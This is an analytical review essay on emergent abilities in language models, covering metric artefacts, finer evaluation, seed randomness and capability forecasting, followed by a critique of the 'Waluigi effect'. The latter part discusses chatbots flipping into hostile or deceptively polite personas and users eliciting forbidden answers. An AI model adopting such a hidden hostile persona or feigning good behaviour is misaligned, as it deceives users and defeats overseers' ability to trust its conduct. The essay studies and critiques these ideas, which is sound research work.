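Many multiple-choice tests need only a one-token answer, so long answers can't cause the jumps there. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to a threshold in the metric. Multiple Choice Grade awards a point if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, in this case the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. Windows on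 Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

A threshold makes the score on a whole test jump only if models cross it on many questions at about the same model size. If the crossings are spread over a wide range of sizes, the average rises gradually.

### Rare successes that a small test records as zero

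Exact match also needs a large test, because small models succeed so rarely. With n questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1/n. If a model's true accuracy is a, then

chance of scoring zero = (1 − a)^n

A model that gets 0.6% of sums right has a 55% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On 1,000 questions, the chance is about 0.2%. The small test makes a weak ability look like no ability, and the first model to score above zero then appears to have gained a new ability.

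This problem affects edit distance less, because each question supplies L tokens to judge and errors on individual tokens are much more common than perfect answers. For multiple-choice questions, where guessing already earns a fair score, a small test mostly adds noise. One task on logical arguments that Wei and colleagues examined has only 32 samples, so a single answer moves the score by about three percentage points.

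A shortage of large models can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. In March 2023, OpenAI offered outside researchers four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These researchers could not test any GPT-3 model in the 26-fold gap between the last two.

### Arithmetic, a benchmark and networks that see

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on those four models. They gave each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and rose steeply for the largest. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance and found gradual improvement. Because the outputs hadn't changed, the difference must have come from the metric.

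They also generated more test questions, though they don't say how many. On the larger test, every model scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

This is good evidence that the smaller models had some ability at arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout, because the 26-fold gap between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters also limits this test. A sudden change in edit distance within that gap would look much the same as a gradual one.

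The next test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers had contributed. If the models themselves changed abruptly, jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for them with a score from earlier work:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighbouring model sizes)

The score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80 from five models of increasing size give a score of 80, while results of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 give a score of 4. Of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible emergence. Wei had also labelled emergent tasks by hand, and only four metrics showed emergence by those labels. Multiple Choice Grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

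That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will occur under them, whatever causes the jumps. The follow-up is more persuasive. BIG-Bench includes the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models, and when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, the jumps disappeared.

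They add that a benchmark this large will produce some jumps by chance, given at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. (Those numbers multiply to roughly 88,000 combinations, although the paper puts the total at about a million.)

In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps deliberately in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of emergence. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric that counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. The researchers produced similar jumps in networks that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when the network got every image in a group right.

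In an interview for AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda calls this an interventional experiment in which the metric is the supposed cause. It proves that a harsh metric can produce a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that one did so on any particular language-model task. The relevant evidence for that is the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs.

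### Do tokens fail independently?

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors aren't independent. They also call the assumption of a constant error rate for every token "empirically false". Unequal error rates barely weaken the argument, because accuracy is then the product of each token's probability of being correct, and it still rises smoothly if each of those probabilities does.

Dependence between tokens matters more. For ten tokens with a 0.95 chance of success each, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.60. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the accuracy would be 0.95. If no answer contained more than one error, it would be 0.50. Addition errors probably cluster somewhat, because a missed carry can make several digits wrong. With more clustering, exact match distorts the underlying improvement less.

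In the GPT-3 test, accuracy fell with answer length roughly as independence predicts, so the approximation seems good enough for answers of up to five digits. It may not hold for outputs of hundreds of tokens, yet the claim that long outputs must fail relies on a similar formula.

### Does the error on each task fall smoothly?

Scaling laws describe the average loss over a very broad collection of text, and any single task is a tiny part of that. Ganguli and colleagues compare the overall loss to a seasonal average and a specific ability to the daily weather. The average can fall smoothly even if some of its parts change suddenly, so we can't infer from the scaling law alone that the error on three-digit sums falls smoothly.

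Wei and colleagues had already looked at this in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They took six BIG-Bench tasks they considered emergent for LaMDA and plotted the loss on the correct answers beside the usual scores. On all six, the loss improved across the small models while the scores stayed close to random. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, since the small models were improving in a way the scores didn't show.

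On the three tasks that required a written answer, however, Wei and colleagues also saw an "elbow" in the loss at the model size where the score rose sharply. In those cases the improvement seems to have sped up, and a harsh metric would only have exaggerated the change. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the model's probabilities for the correct and incorrect options rose together at first and separated only at a certain size, where accuracy improved. A forecaster therefore can't use a steady rise in the correct answer's probability to predict when the model will start to prefer that answer.

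Wei and colleagues had also warned that exact match could make many small improvements look like a sudden one. They rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are harsh metrics too. BLEU, for instance, counts shared sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In their simulations, both metrics drop steeply as the error per token rises from 5% to 10%. Their reply is incomplete because they didn't analyse BLEURT.

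"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also allows that some jumps could be real, and that other explanations could be true alongside the one based on metrics. The loss might follow a power law whose slope changes at certain model sizes, or models might learn many separate skills one at a time, with some tasks needing several of them together.

### Is partial credit the right measure?

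Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, gives the example of 100 plus 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Miranda makes a similar point in the AIhub interview, observing that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit. But edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness. Both 376 and 978 are one digit away from the right answer, 378, although 978 is off by 600. A model could also earn credit for getting the last digit right without being able to add multi-digit numbers.

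For many purposes only complete success counts. An accounting program that gets only most digits right is useless, and a nearly correct attack on a computer system may do nothing. CSET therefore argues that all-or-nothing metrics often matter more in practice. In other cases partial credit is hard to define. A correct program can be written in many ways, so its similarity to one reference answer is a poor measure of whether it works. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford, includes a doubt about whether many abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probabilities of single tokens.

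Whether GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is real depends on which metric is appropriate. The jump disappears if edit distance is the proper measure, but it is real if a sum should be scored as right or wrong. In that case, Schaeffer and colleagues have explained the jump as the result of many small improvements that together make whole answers correct. This second reading seems better for arithmetic, and better still for dangerous abilities. If it is right, forecasters could also watch a gradual metric for early signs of a change in right-or-wrong accuracy.

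### From "some" abilities to a debunked theory

In the final paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". They made a stronger claim in the abstract of the April 2023 preprint, where they called existing claims "creations of the researcher's analyses". The version of the limitations quoted at the time by The Decoder, a technology news site, also lacked the word "some". Even in the final abstract, they attribute emergent abilities in general to the choice of metric, so both they and journalists overstated the result.

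In April 2023, before the preprint appeared, the American television programme *60 Minutes* had exaggerated in the other direction, telling viewers that AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills. When the preprint appeared, Vice's *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers* carried an email from the three researchers that connected their findings to fears that the next model might unpredictably turn deceptive or malicious. They wrote that they had found "no giant leap of capability". Their experiments had covered arithmetic, benchmark tasks and images, but not deception.

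Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, went further in its article *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and quotes Schaeffer as expecting that "we should be able to see it coming". These are claims about predictability, but the experiments mainly concerned how sharply abilities appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored existing models, and CSET points out that researchers devised the smoother metrics only after they had seen the jumps. In this work, nobody had yet used such a metric to forecast an ability in a model before it was trained.

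On 14 December 2023, leaders of the US House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new AI safety institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). CSET quotes the committee as describing the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". That paper's examples included three private models, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query these models and had listed this as a limitation of their study.

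## Emergent abilities: what remained after the metric changed

Some of the sudden jumps in performance became gradual when researchers changed the metric. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts this but argues that people want the exact answer for many tasks, such as arithmetic. A smooth metric would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He and his co-authors had seen loss improve in small models but couldn't predict from it when accuracy would rise sharply.

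Wei also points to the tasks where the loss curve itself had bent sharply, and to others where the score falls over several model sizes before it rises steeply. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but Wei writes that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models trained with half as much computation.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, makes a related argument on Windows on Theory. One wrong step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. If each of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.90, the whole chain succeeds about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 61% at 0.99 per step. The critics of emergence had used the same multiplication to explain exact-match scores, but in Barak's example the task itself is all-or-nothing. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into steps before solving it, so there may be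 no partial score to track.

### Successes too rare for an ordinary test

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict right-or-wrong metric and measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question again and again until it has been right r times, usually once or twice, or has used up a maximum of around 100,000 attempts. Then

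estimated success rate = r / number of attempts

The estimate is rough, averaging about twice the true rate when successes are rare and r is 2. But it can distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in fifty thousand, where an ordinary test would usually record zero for both.

If the loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, the earlier argument about exact match predicts

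success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. On a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N, this is a straight line. Hu and colleagues trained two series of small models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. For the predictions below, they treated each question separately and used the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones.

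| Test | Measured score | Predicted score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code series) | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (mixed series) | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding (mixed series) | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed series) | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

HumanEval is a coding test, and Emoji Movie asks which film a row of emoji represents. The abstract quotes only the 0.05% figure, the best of the four results. The forecast also covered a short range, since the largest model used only about two and a half times the computation of the next largest. Still, Emoji Movie was a standard example of emergence, and small models were improving steadily at it while ordinary tests scored them at zero. Much of the apparent jump on that task came from coarse measurement.

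The results differed on eight other BIG-Bench tasks, which test whether a model can pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples in the prompt. On five, the success rate grew faster and faster compared with the straight line, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, so the curves were incomplete. Each task had only 20 test questions.

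Barak's many steps can't explain this acceleration. If every step follows the formula, the easy steps improve quickly at first, then the hardest step holds the whole task back, so growth slows compared with the straight line, as Hu and colleagues prove. Progress on a task with many steps can look sudden on an ordinary plot, but with fine enough measurement, the task should be among the more predictable ones.

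For the accelerating tasks, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several internal routes to the answer, and that a route that improves faster with size eventually overtakes one that worked better in small models. A curve that models two such routes fits the data better, but it has four adjustable parameters instead of two, and Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial.

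### A threshold in the loss

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used a method that does. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared them by loss instead of size on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

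Scores rose steadily as the loss fell on eight of the twelve datasets. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions, and two versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each in a different language.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with smooth metrics, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options, did improve in models that hadn't reached the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each option a probability of 0.25. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. A similar effect may partly explain the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found for LaMDA in 2023.

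A smooth metric doesn't always remove the jump, but the effect that remains here is modest, since scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. There is no critical model size, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation. The figure of 2.2 is specific to this training text and tokenizer, so losses from other models aren't directly comparable with it.

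### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A year after their paper on the mirage, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, with six colleagues, qualified the remedy they had proposed. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step in five model families and on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute.

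The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On the ARC Challenge science test, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. After the probabilities of the listed options were rescaled to add up to one, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Converting the result to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead weakened it little further, but couldn't reverse the loss from rescaling.

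A multiple-choice score can be hard to predict even if it never jumps, because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.5, it doesn't. A forecaster who knows exactly how the 0.4 will grow still can't predict the score without knowing how the model will divide the rest, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out changes in that division.

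### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the seed, which sets random elements of training such as the starting values. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into two groups, only one of which had learned a method that worked on longer numbers.

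The share of successful models grew gradually with size. If, for example, 30% of models succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at the third, a researcher who trains one model of each size might see failure, failure and success, and report a jump at the third size. Another researcher using different random seeds might see the jump at the second size. The differences between their models would be real, but they would be wrong to call either size critical.

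The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a smooth metric, the loss on the worst token of each answer. They found one abrupt change with size. No model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers, but some three-layer models could. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, one group of models scored near zero, far worse than guessing, and another scored 25% or more. The near-zero models had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so much of the "ability" that separated the groups was knowing how to answer with a valid letter. The format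 might also play some part in the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, but it can't explain the one on GSM8K, where models write their answers freely.

Differences between random seeds may also explain why some of the scores Wei reported fall before they rise. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size. The average among successful models did not fall, so the drop came from a lower chance of success.

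In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on luck in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. The others learned it at varying points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved versions of the model.

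They then intervened on attention, the part of a model that controls how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the first saved version that succeeded and imposed them on the version saved just before it, which had failed. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that an abrupt change inside a model can cause an abrupt change in its behaviour, at least on single short prompts and in models hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3. "Abrupt" here means between one saved version and the next, usually 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

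*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual cause. Barak describes networks that learn to tell whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Their error drops suddenly, but the connections they need for the task strengthen more gradually, so someone who knew which connections to watch would have seen the drop coming.

### Forecasts from models that fail

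Wei had asked whether anyone could use small models to predict when an exact score would take off. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to do it over a short range. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They fine-tuned saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, on different amounts of data and fitted

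loss at take-off = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants. To forecast the take-off without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method worked. The method could predict take-off with 4.3 times the computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a common-sense test. In a final trial on hard coding problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would take off at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this with.

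A method from November 2026 reaches much further. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made tests easier by giving models help, for instance the first part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it. More help acted much like more computation, so they fitted a single curve to both. Above a minimum score, accuracy depends on

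β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and the three β's are constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

To forecast further ahead, van Adrichem and colleagues let a stronger model that could see the solution influence the choice of each token. In one case, they fitted a curve to models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations and used it to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, simpler kinds of help cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. Random variation mattered here too, as the average error of the longer-range method was 10.2 points with one seed for each amount of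 computation and 3.3 when the researchers averaged over several.

The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which may be hard to get for abilities beyond current models. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model in a family scored zero, on the grounds that prediction there is trivial. But a forecaster could raise a false alarm in these cases, so a method for anticipating dangerous abilities should be tested on them.

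Sudden jumps are one of several obstacles to predicting how performance changes with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Scores on a test of common sense followed an irregular pattern in one study and a predictable one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

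A neural network can learn some of this irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one trained to extrapolate from a model's past scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard curves. But it has little information to extrapolate from when those scores are a long run of zeros.

### Is it only in-context learning?

In 2024, Lu and colleagues offered a rival explanation, arguing that in-context learning may account for the many abilities that seem to emerge. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, usually from a few examples. In their view, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions can do a task without examples because the instruction triggers the same process. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which endorses this account, cites about 1,000 experiments in which the tasks that models could do from examples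 overlapped heavily with those that instruction-tuned models could do without any.

The overlap is suggestive, but it would also appear if both kinds of success depended on the same knowledge or if some tasks were easier than others. Lu and colleagues suppose that in-context learning grows stronger with model size until it reaches a critical point for each task. Even if they are right, the jump at that point still has to be explained. The five accelerating tasks in the PassUntil study were themselves tests of in-context learning. Under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, however the larger models acquire it.

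Later models have made the account less reassuring. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a check, so results from instruction-tuned models may not apply to newer models. More importantly, in-context learning does not obviously limit what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3, a test from 2026, puts a player in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the rules without instructions. A model that succeeds could well be using in-context learning, but this would still be a considerable ability.

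### ARC-AGI-3 and jumps between dates

The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is one of the results that look most like an emergent ability. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

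Wei and colleagues define emergence as a difference between smaller and larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalises this to a sequence of models ordered by one quantity, such as size, training time or the variety of the data, and compared on a stated measure of performance. A calendar date is not such a quantity, because the leading models of March and November may differ in size, training text, fine-tuning and the amount of reasoning they do before acting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can shift scores substantially with no extra computation in the first stage.

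The software around a model also affects its score. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Scores from two dates are also little evidence of a sudden jump, since a steady gain of about ten points a month would raise the score from under 1% to 79% in the same time. The improvement is real, but it isn't evidence that models cross a critical size. To test that, a developer would have to train models that differ only in size and give each one many attempts at the same environments. For anyone preparing for new abilities, the fact that the improvement took only eight months may matter more than whether it counts as emergent.

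### How much of the claim survived

The claim that abilities emerge sharply has been weakened more than the claim that they emerge unpredictably. Little evidence still supports a critical size at which models in general gain an ability, because the point where performance starts to rise varies with the training text, the amount of training and the random seed. The evidence for abrupt learning within a single training run has held up in small models. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a third of the datasets still showed a threshold, beyond which performance improved gradually. The original claim of sharpness therefore applies more narrowly, and coarse measurement largely explains the sharpness seen on tasks such as Emoji Movie.

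The claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable has also been narrowed, but on thinner evidence. Wei thought some abilities could not be predicted even from models trained with half as much computation. Researchers have since forecast sharp rises in ability from models trained with a quarter as much and, in one case, a score from models trained with a thousandth as much. The score forecast covers one family of models on one set of school maths problems, and larger models could already solve some of those problems when the forecast was made. All these methods require someone to choose the task in advance, so they cannot warn of an ability that nobody has thought to test.

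## The Waluigi effect: the argument and its premises

The Waluigi effect is a worry about the training that is meant to make a model behave well. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has a villainous counterpart, Waluigi.

Cleo Nardo proposed the effect in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI safety. At the time, people had been posting conversations in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned rude and rebellious. Nardo claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Nardo concluded that, if the theory was correct, RLHF could never be an adequate way to make AI safe and was probably increasing the risk of a catastrophe.

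### A model as a mixture of characters

Nardo's argument rests on simulator theory, which holds that a language model can continue text in the manner of any of the people, fictional characters and other sources behind its training text. Each of these characters starts with a probability that depends on the training. The text so far then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of character s ∝ old probability of s × probability that s would produce this text

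The model's prediction is an average over all the characters:

P(next token) = Σ_s (probability of s) × P_s(next token)

For example, a prompt might introduce Alice as a smart, honest assistant with access to an encyclopaedia. Characters described this way tend to give correct answers, so the model's answers should improve. If the prompt instead gives Jane an IQ of 9,000, the text resembles bad fiction, where supposed geniuses often blunder. Nardo therefore expects Jane to make more mistakes than Alice, although the post reports no measurements of this. Adding that the story is completely true wouldn't help much, because fiction can include that claim too.

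The general picture still has supporters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a chatbot as one character that later training draws out of the many a base model can simulate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports an experiment that gives some evidence of the updating. The prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, but the text that followed was in a different character's voice. The model gave the first tokens of that text low probabilities, and its predictions improved over the next several dozen tokens. Bayesian updating would produce this pattern, but so would any prediction method that adapts to the style of a text.

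A deeper problem is that there is more than one way to divide the same predictions into characters, as Nardo acknowledged in the comments under the post. Anyone who says a model contains a Waluigi has to explain why their division is the right one.

### Three reasons to expect the opposite

Nardo's main example is a chatbot called Bob. In the prompt, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob is being forced to say this and secretly loves croissants. The text fits two kinds of character, a Luigi who means what he says and a Waluigi who is pretending. Nardo gives three reasons for taking the Waluigi possibility seriously, and considers them three versions of the same explanation.

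One premise is that people tend to write down rules where someone is likely to break them. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, a visitor would expect the subject to come up more often there than on a forum without the ban. A model trained on the internet could learn to associate rules with violations. This is plausible, but violations may still be rare even if a rule makes them more likely. The argument also depends on a rule appearing in the text, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and needn't put any rule in the prompt.

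The next reason is that a character's opposite is cheap to specify. Nardo represents ChatGPT as a list of traits with numbers attached. Politeness (+0.8), liberal politics and intelligence get positive numbers, while racism (−0.7) and deceit get negative ones. The traits are complicated ideas, but the plus and minus signs contain very little information. If K is the length of the shortest program that describes something (its Kolmogorov complexity), then

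K(Waluigi given Luigi) ≪ K(Waluigi)

Once training has located Luigi, a user only has to flip the signs.

Nardo suspected that a better measure of complexity would be −log₂ of the probability that the model already gives to the character. On this measure, a character with a probability of one in a thousand has a complexity of about ten bits. But a base model has been trained on plenty of text about both kind and unkind people, so both characters have low complexity before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning for kindness makes the unkind one only slightly easier to specify. The argument also omits that a user who wants the opposite character from a trained model must overcome the training as well as specify that character. Training may make the opposite easier to specify, but it also adds the difficulty of overcoming it, so Nardo's claim is true only if the first effect is larger.

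The last reason is that stories usually have an antagonist. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family. Cruella de Vil, who hates dogs and wants fur, is close to their exact inversion, and a reader who has met the couple could guess a good deal about her. But Roger never turns into Cruella, who is a separate character. For a helpful assistant to turn hostile, the model would have to follow a narrower convention, in which the hero was a villain all along. A chat between a user and an assistant can also go on for a long time without a villain.

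### Easy to bring out, and hard to reverse?

Nardo's post makes four separate claims, listed here from most to least plausible: a character's opposite is easy to bring out, a model that flips to the opposite does not flip back, a long enough conversation will end in a flip, and RLHF makes the problem worse.

Users could certainly get chatbots to misbehave in 2023, but Nardo claimed that training had made this easier. Testing that claim requires comparing a model with the same model before training. One commenter under the post called the framing bizarre, arguing that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be nice, which made nasty answers harder to get, and that each success then attracted more attention because it was unusual. LessWrong's reference page, *Waluigi Effect* (2023), omits the comparison and defines the effect as the ease with which users can prompt a model to switch to an opposite personality.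 That claim is easier to defend, but it could be true even if training had made the switch harder.

The argument for one-way flips depends on an asymmetry, which Nardo puts this way: "Polite people are always polite; rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite." A polite answer fits both Luigi and Waluigi, while a rude one fits only Waluigi. An example from the comments makes this exact. Luigi always outputs A, and Waluigi outputs A or B with equal chance. The average evidence that each output gives for the true character over the other (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is then

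if Luigi is the true character: log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

if Waluigi is the true character: ½ log₂(0.5 / 1) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0) = infinite

Each A favours Luigi by two to one, but a single B rules him out for good.

The likelihood ratio is infinite only if Luigi never outputs B. But polite people sometimes snap, and fiction has many gruff characters with good hearts. If Luigi outputs B 1% of the time, one B favours Waluigi by only 50 to 1. If Waluigi keeps choosing evenly between A and B, six A's in a row cancel that out.

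As evidence that flips are one-way, Nardo reported that Bing's chatbot never became friendly again after it turned hostile. A commenter disagreed, having seen it go back to being a fairly normal assistant in some conversations. In the conversation Nardo singled out, an argument about when the film *Avatar* was showing, the user had never tried to steer it back. The commenter had also got one forbidden answer out of ChatGPT, which then returned to its usual good behaviour. Nardo asked how the commenter knew that this was Luigi and not a deceptive Waluigi. The question is fair under the theory, but if any polite answer might come from a hidden Waluigi, no return to politeness could count as evidence against one-way flips.

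### Must a long conversation end in a flip?

Nardo argued that a model's Waluigis are "attractor states", which the model eventually falls into, because every reply carries some risk of a flip and no flip can be undone. Several commenters pointed out that the risk doesn't stay the same from one reply to the next.

Take the Luigi and Waluigi of the earlier example and give them equal probabilities at the start. After n A's in a row,

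probability of Waluigi = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

and the chance that the next output is B is half of that.

| A's so far | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that the next output is B | Chance of getting this far without a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 51.6% |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 50.05% |

The chance of never producing a B levels off at one half, so the chance of ever producing one is also one half, which was Waluigi's probability at the start. A perfect Bayesian predictor that generates text from its own predictions behaves as if someone had picked one of the characters at the beginning and kept to it.

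Other commenters tried to defend the conclusion by pointing out that a model has a limited context window. Suppose the model can use only the last ten outputs, and Waluigi outputs only B's after his first B. Because the window holds at most ten A's, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1/1025. The chance of a B therefore never falls below 1/2050 per step, and a B is certain to appear eventually. If the first ten outputs are all A's, the first B takes another 2,050 steps on average. After that, the window always contains a B, so the model never returns to Luigi.

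The repair makes the flip one-way only because it adds an assumption about how Waluigi behaves after his first B. If he kept choosing evenly between A and B, he would eventually produce ten A's in a row. The last B would then drop out of the window, and his probability would fall back to 1/1025. This would take 2,046 steps on average, so in the long run the model would spend about half its time in each condition. The limited window by itself makes flips certain in both directions.

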